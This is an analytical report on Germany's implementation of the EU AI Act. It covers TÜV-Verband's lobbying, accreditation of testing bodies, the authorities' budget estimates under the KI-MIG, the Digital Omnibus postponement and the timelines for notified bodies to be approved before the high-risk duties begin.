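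The present regulation also forbids accreditation bodies to compete with each other (Article 6) because, according to its recitals, competition could commercialise what is supposed to be the last level of control over testing. TÜV-Verband accepts that accreditation is a public function and would let testers go abroad only when a service is unavailable at home. However, its definition of availability includes speed, and a tester could choose among all the foreign bodies offering the service. An accreditation body that examines applicants slowly and thoroughly could therefore lose them to a faster one. The risk would be modest if testers rarely used the exception, and much greater if national bodies were often late.

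Keeping the DAkkS, the home accreditation body, as an observer would be an easy precaution. The DAkkS could see how a foreign accreditation body examined a German tester and raise concerns, but it could not veto or delay the procedure. TÜV-Verband considers even this unnecessary but does not explain what harm an observer would do. It also does not say whether the foreign body would keep monitoring the tester once the accreditation service became available in Germany.

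The publication duty has no comparable drawback. It would let testers plan and governments see where more assessors are needed, and an accreditation body could meet it without changing its standards. In 2025 the association complained that the DAkkS had no transition rules for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which is some evidence that the duty is needed in AI. That standard is separate from the AI Act's compulsory tests, but assessing certifiers for it requires some of the same expertise.

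TÜV-Verband's 2025 paper also asks the EU to examine whether a European accreditation agency could make accreditation more uniform. If a single agency applied one set of rules, testing bodies would have no reason to look for a lenient accreditor, but the agency would take years to set up and could develop its own backlog.

In Germany, the right to seek accreditation abroad would matter most in biometrics, where the KI-MIG makes the DAkkS responsible for assessing testers of AI systems. It would help a company that tests X-ray software much less, because the ZLG must confirm the company's AI competence and a foreign accreditation certificate would not replace that decision.

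## Staff, money and time for testing capacity

German testers can now apply for approval, but people with enough knowledge of AI must examine their applications before the duties for high-risk systems begin. TÜV-Verband has called for speed since 2024. It first urged parliament to pass the law quickly and, since the law passed, has asked for staff, technology and working procedures.

### From the 2024 appeal to the Omnibus

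Joachim Bühler made his appeal not to wait for the next government in November 2024, while presenting a survey on the use of AI. According to Börsen-Zeitung, he called delays "harmful in terms of competition policy" and wanted Germany to quickly develop a standardised lead market for AI testing and certification, so that trustworthy AI from Europe would have a selling point. Of the roughly 1,000 people surveyed, 83 percent considered mandatory safety tests by independent organisations a precondition for safe and ethical AI. The trade site BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V* also lists an item from the association on passing important rules before new elections, dated 14 November 2024, eight days after the coalition broke up.

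Bühler promised planning certainty for companies and testers, and better protection for citizens. The competition argument applies better to testers than to AI developers, because only testers need a German authority's approval before they can start.

By early 2026 the association was also trying to influence the Digital Omnibus. Some industry groups and politicians wanted to move high-risk products from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that sector laws would regulate the AI in them. TÜV-Verband opposed this in its *Offener Brief* (2026), a two-page paper it sent to Berlin on 11 March. It argued that each sector would have to write its own AI requirements, with no guarantee of when or whether that would happen, and that most existing rules for toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain none. The association accepted simplification, but wanted it to come through guidelines on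 how the AI Act and the sector laws fit together.

Nine organisations signed the letter. Three of them have a commercial interest in outside tests: TÜV-Verband, its members' joint venture TÜV AI.Lab, and the testing company DEKRA. The others include AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, and the Open Knowledge Foundation, so support for common rules also came from groups with no testing business.

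The dispute became more public in April, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for easier European rules on industrial AI at the opening of the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, as heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reports. TÜV-Verband opposed this and warned of a regulatory vacuum lasting years and a patchwork of rules, standards and deadlines, according to Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026), a summary of the association's press release. The association also expected companies to put less work into the committees that write AI standards.

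How long the vacuum might last depends on how quickly the EU can write new sector rules. TÜV AI.Lab's *KI in sektoraler Regulierung* (2026), published a month before the fair, expected them to take effect in the early 2030s at the earliest, but it assumed a much larger change than the one negotiators agreed on 7 May. They agreed to take only machinery out of the AI Act's direct application and left the Commission to add the AI requirements through delegated acts, which it can adopt without a full new law, according to Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026). The Commission's deadline is August 2028, but manufacturers and testers may still not have usable requirements by then.

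TÜV-Verband criticised the agreement's exit for machinery as a source of legal uncertainty and more bureaucracy, but welcomed the longer deadlines for the AI Act, according to datensicherheit.de's *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Sektor-Exit’* (2026). Although the association had demanded speed for 18 months, its support for a delay makes sense because its members gain customers only if they have their approvals when the duties begin.

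After the Bundesrat approved the KI-MIG in July, TÜV-Verband's AI policy officer, Patrick Gilroy, asked the federal government and the states to conclude their administrative agreement straight after the summer break. He also asked them to give the Bundesnetzagentur the staff and technology to work effectively from the start. The association welcomed the plan to bring market surveillance together at the agency while keeping proven sector structures. This is its clearest known statement on how Germany should organise supervision, and it was made after the decision. The association is not known to have said how many posts or how much money it considers enough.

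### What the government planned to spend

Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill for the KI-MIG, estimates costs for the Bundesnetzagentur that add up to about €13.5 million a year from 2026 to 2028. About €6.2 million of this is for staff (€3.678 million), materials (€1.137 million) and overheads (€1.416 million). Another €6.3 million is for other running costs, mainly IT and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out AI systems under official supervision. The remaining €1 million a year is for one-off costs, which continue until 2028.

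| Body | New posts | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 43 | €13.5 million until 2028, then €12.5 million |
| BSI, the federal cybersecurity office | 13 | €2.5 million |
| ZITiS, which advises security authorities on technology | 8 | €1.5 million, plus €850,000 once |
| BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety | 5 | €1.0 million from 2027 |
| BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | €1.0 million |
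| DAkkS | No figure | No figure |

These are estimates of need, and the yearly budget negotiations decide what the authorities get. According to the bill, the estimates are uncertain because the authorities have had no comparable task before. The bill also forecasts a shortage of AI specialists. It says that KoKIVO, the agency's advice centre for the other authorities, will have to hire outside experts because its own staff are often generalists without expertise in particular fields of AI.

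Approving testers accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the law's annual cost to federal, state and local authorities, which the bill estimates at €49 million. In the bill's estimates, this work takes the Bundesnetzagentur 1,600 hours a year, roughly one full-time official, and costs about €108,000. The figures for the BSI are about 1,380 hours and €87,000. The sandbox costs the Bundesnetzagentur more than 20 times as much as approving testers.

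One specialist may be enough if only a few companies apply, but the bill gives no expected number of applications, so its estimate is hard to check. The bill also puts the states' cost for approving and notifying testers at zero, which is a more obvious problem. The ZLG, which approves medical device testers, is a joint body of the states. Perhaps the government expected it to absorb the extra work, but someone there still has to judge whether a tester understands training data and model errors.

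The missing figure for the DAkkS is less surprising, because it charges applicants fees. But the bill gives no way to tell whether the DAkkS will have enough assessors for AI. If it needs them before the first applicants pay, it will have to find the money elsewhere or delay hiring.

Gilroy's request to equip the Bundesnetzagentur is reasonable, especially if the states hand it tasks whose costs the bill did not include. But most of the 43 posts for the agency are for market surveillance and other tasks, so filling them quickly would do little to help a TÜV company waiting for the DAkkS to accredit it or for the ZLG to examine its file.

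### Counting back from the deadlines

Germany missed the EU's deadline for naming its authorities by 361 days. On 24 July 2026, five days before the KI-MIG took effect, the EU published the Omnibus with new dates for high-risk systems, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association, includes a deadline that matters to product testers. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit for AI in products, and on what conditions.

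| Date | Event | Distance from the KI-MIG's start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU deadline for naming national authorities | 361 days before |
| 29 July 2026 | KI-MIG takes effect | |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the duties for Annex III systems | 4 days after |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission's deadline for limiting duties for AI in products | About 12 months after |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III systems, such as facial recognition | About 16 months after |
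| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products, such as medical devices | About 24 months after |

Before the KI-MIG took effect on 29 July 2026, no German authority had the legal power to notify testers under the Act, so Germany began with no notified bodies of its own. Without the postponement, a German company that wanted to test facial recognition would have had four days between that date and the first duties. Four of the postponement's 16 months had passed by early December.

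Even 16 months is short, because a tester must both get approved and finish its work by the deadline. If it needs six months to examine a facial recognition system, it must be a notified body by early June 2027. Accredited testers are subject to a two-week objection period, so the German authority must send the notification by about 19 May. That leaves less than ten months from the KI-MIG's start for the DAkkS to prepare its assessment criteria and examine the tester, and for the notifying authority to decide. A tester that applies in December 2026 has five and a half months to get through this process.

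The six months are only an assumption, since a simpler system might need less time and a provider that cannot supply good documentation might need far more. The calculation still shows where time can be lost. The objection period is fixed and short, and the notifying authority can reuse much of the accreditation evidence, so whether testers are ready is most likely to depend on the DAkkS's work for facial recognition and on the ZLG's examination of AI competence for medical software.

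The Medical Device Regulation gives some idea of how long such an examination can take. Testers could apply under it from 26 November 2017. The British Standards Institution was the first to be designated, in January 2019, after about 14 months, and TÜV SÜD followed in May, after about 18 months. Both had long tested medical devices under the previous rules.

If approval took as long as it did for the British tester, a company that applied on the day the KI-MIG took effect would be approved at the end of September 2027, two months before the duties for facial recognition begin. If approval took as long as it did for TÜV SÜD, the company would be approved at the end of January 2028. That would be too late for the first deadline, the one for facial recognition, and would leave a medical device tester about six months before the second deadline.

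The comparison probably overstates the delay. Under the Medical Device Regulation, experts from the Commission and other member states help assess each applicant, which the AI Act does not require. A tester that already holds a medical device approval also has less to prove under the AI Act's competence requirements. But the assessors in 2026 have to learn how to judge an AI tester, whereas those in 2017 already knew their subject well. An approval time of around a year seems plausible, which would be enough for medical software but very tight for facial recognition.

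Medical device testers also don't know exactly which of the AI Act's requirements they will have to check, because the Commission may remove some of them for medical devices as late as August 2027. Waiting for this decision would leave testers a year for approval and their first assessments, while starting earlier risks training staff for checks they never have to make. Starting early still looks like the better choice, because knowledge of training data and model errors is useful whichever requirements remain.

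Under Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. An X-ray program sold before August 2028 can therefore stay on sale in the same form, and testers will not have to assess every existing product at once. This helps less with software that the manufacturer often retrains or extends.

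### Missing standards and the number of tests

Industry associations had a different explanation for why the AI Act's timetable could not work. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) blamed missing standards and guidance, and called on the EU to settle the dates first and then examine the rest of the Act without time pressure. BDI (2026) also wanted a separate decision on the extension because the ordinary legislative procedure is slow. After the May agreement, *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, called the postponement urgently needed and welcomed the end of duplicate tests and paperwork.

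The argument about standards is strong. The AI Act requires "suitable" accuracy and robustness, but providers need more exact criteria to build and test against, and so do testers. Without standards, two notified bodies could demand different evidence for the same kind of system, and the DAkkS would find it harder to decide what testers must be able to check.

The lack of finished standards is a reason to start the duties later, but it does not justify naming the authorities late. Germany could have decided in 2025 who approves testers, even before any standard was finished, and the DAkkS and the ZLG could have used the time to find specialists. TÜV-Verband is right on this point. The testers and industry both welcomed more time, but they disagreed over machinery and other products.

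*Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the industry association ZVEI, cites a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in extra compliance costs for a single high-risk AI product. The estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 if the manufacturer can use existing systems, such as those for risk management. ZVEI believes the true costs are higher. A medical device manufacturer should be closer to the lower range because it must run quality and risk management anyway. The tester's fee is only one part of the compliance costs in these estimates.

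Slow approval of testers would affect far fewer companies than the argument over standards. The provider of the applicant-ranking program must meet its duties from December 2027, but it can do so even if Germany has no notified body, because only some biometric systems in Annex III need an outside test. If the standards are late again, more biometric systems will need one just when the DAkkS finds it hardest to accredit testers.

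If German testers are not ready, providers can still use testers abroad. This may be a minor inconvenience for a facial recognition company with a new product. A medical device manufacturer has more to lose, because its current tester already knows the product. If that tester lacks approval for AI in August 2028, the manufacturer must either wait to sell a new version or explain the whole device to another tester.
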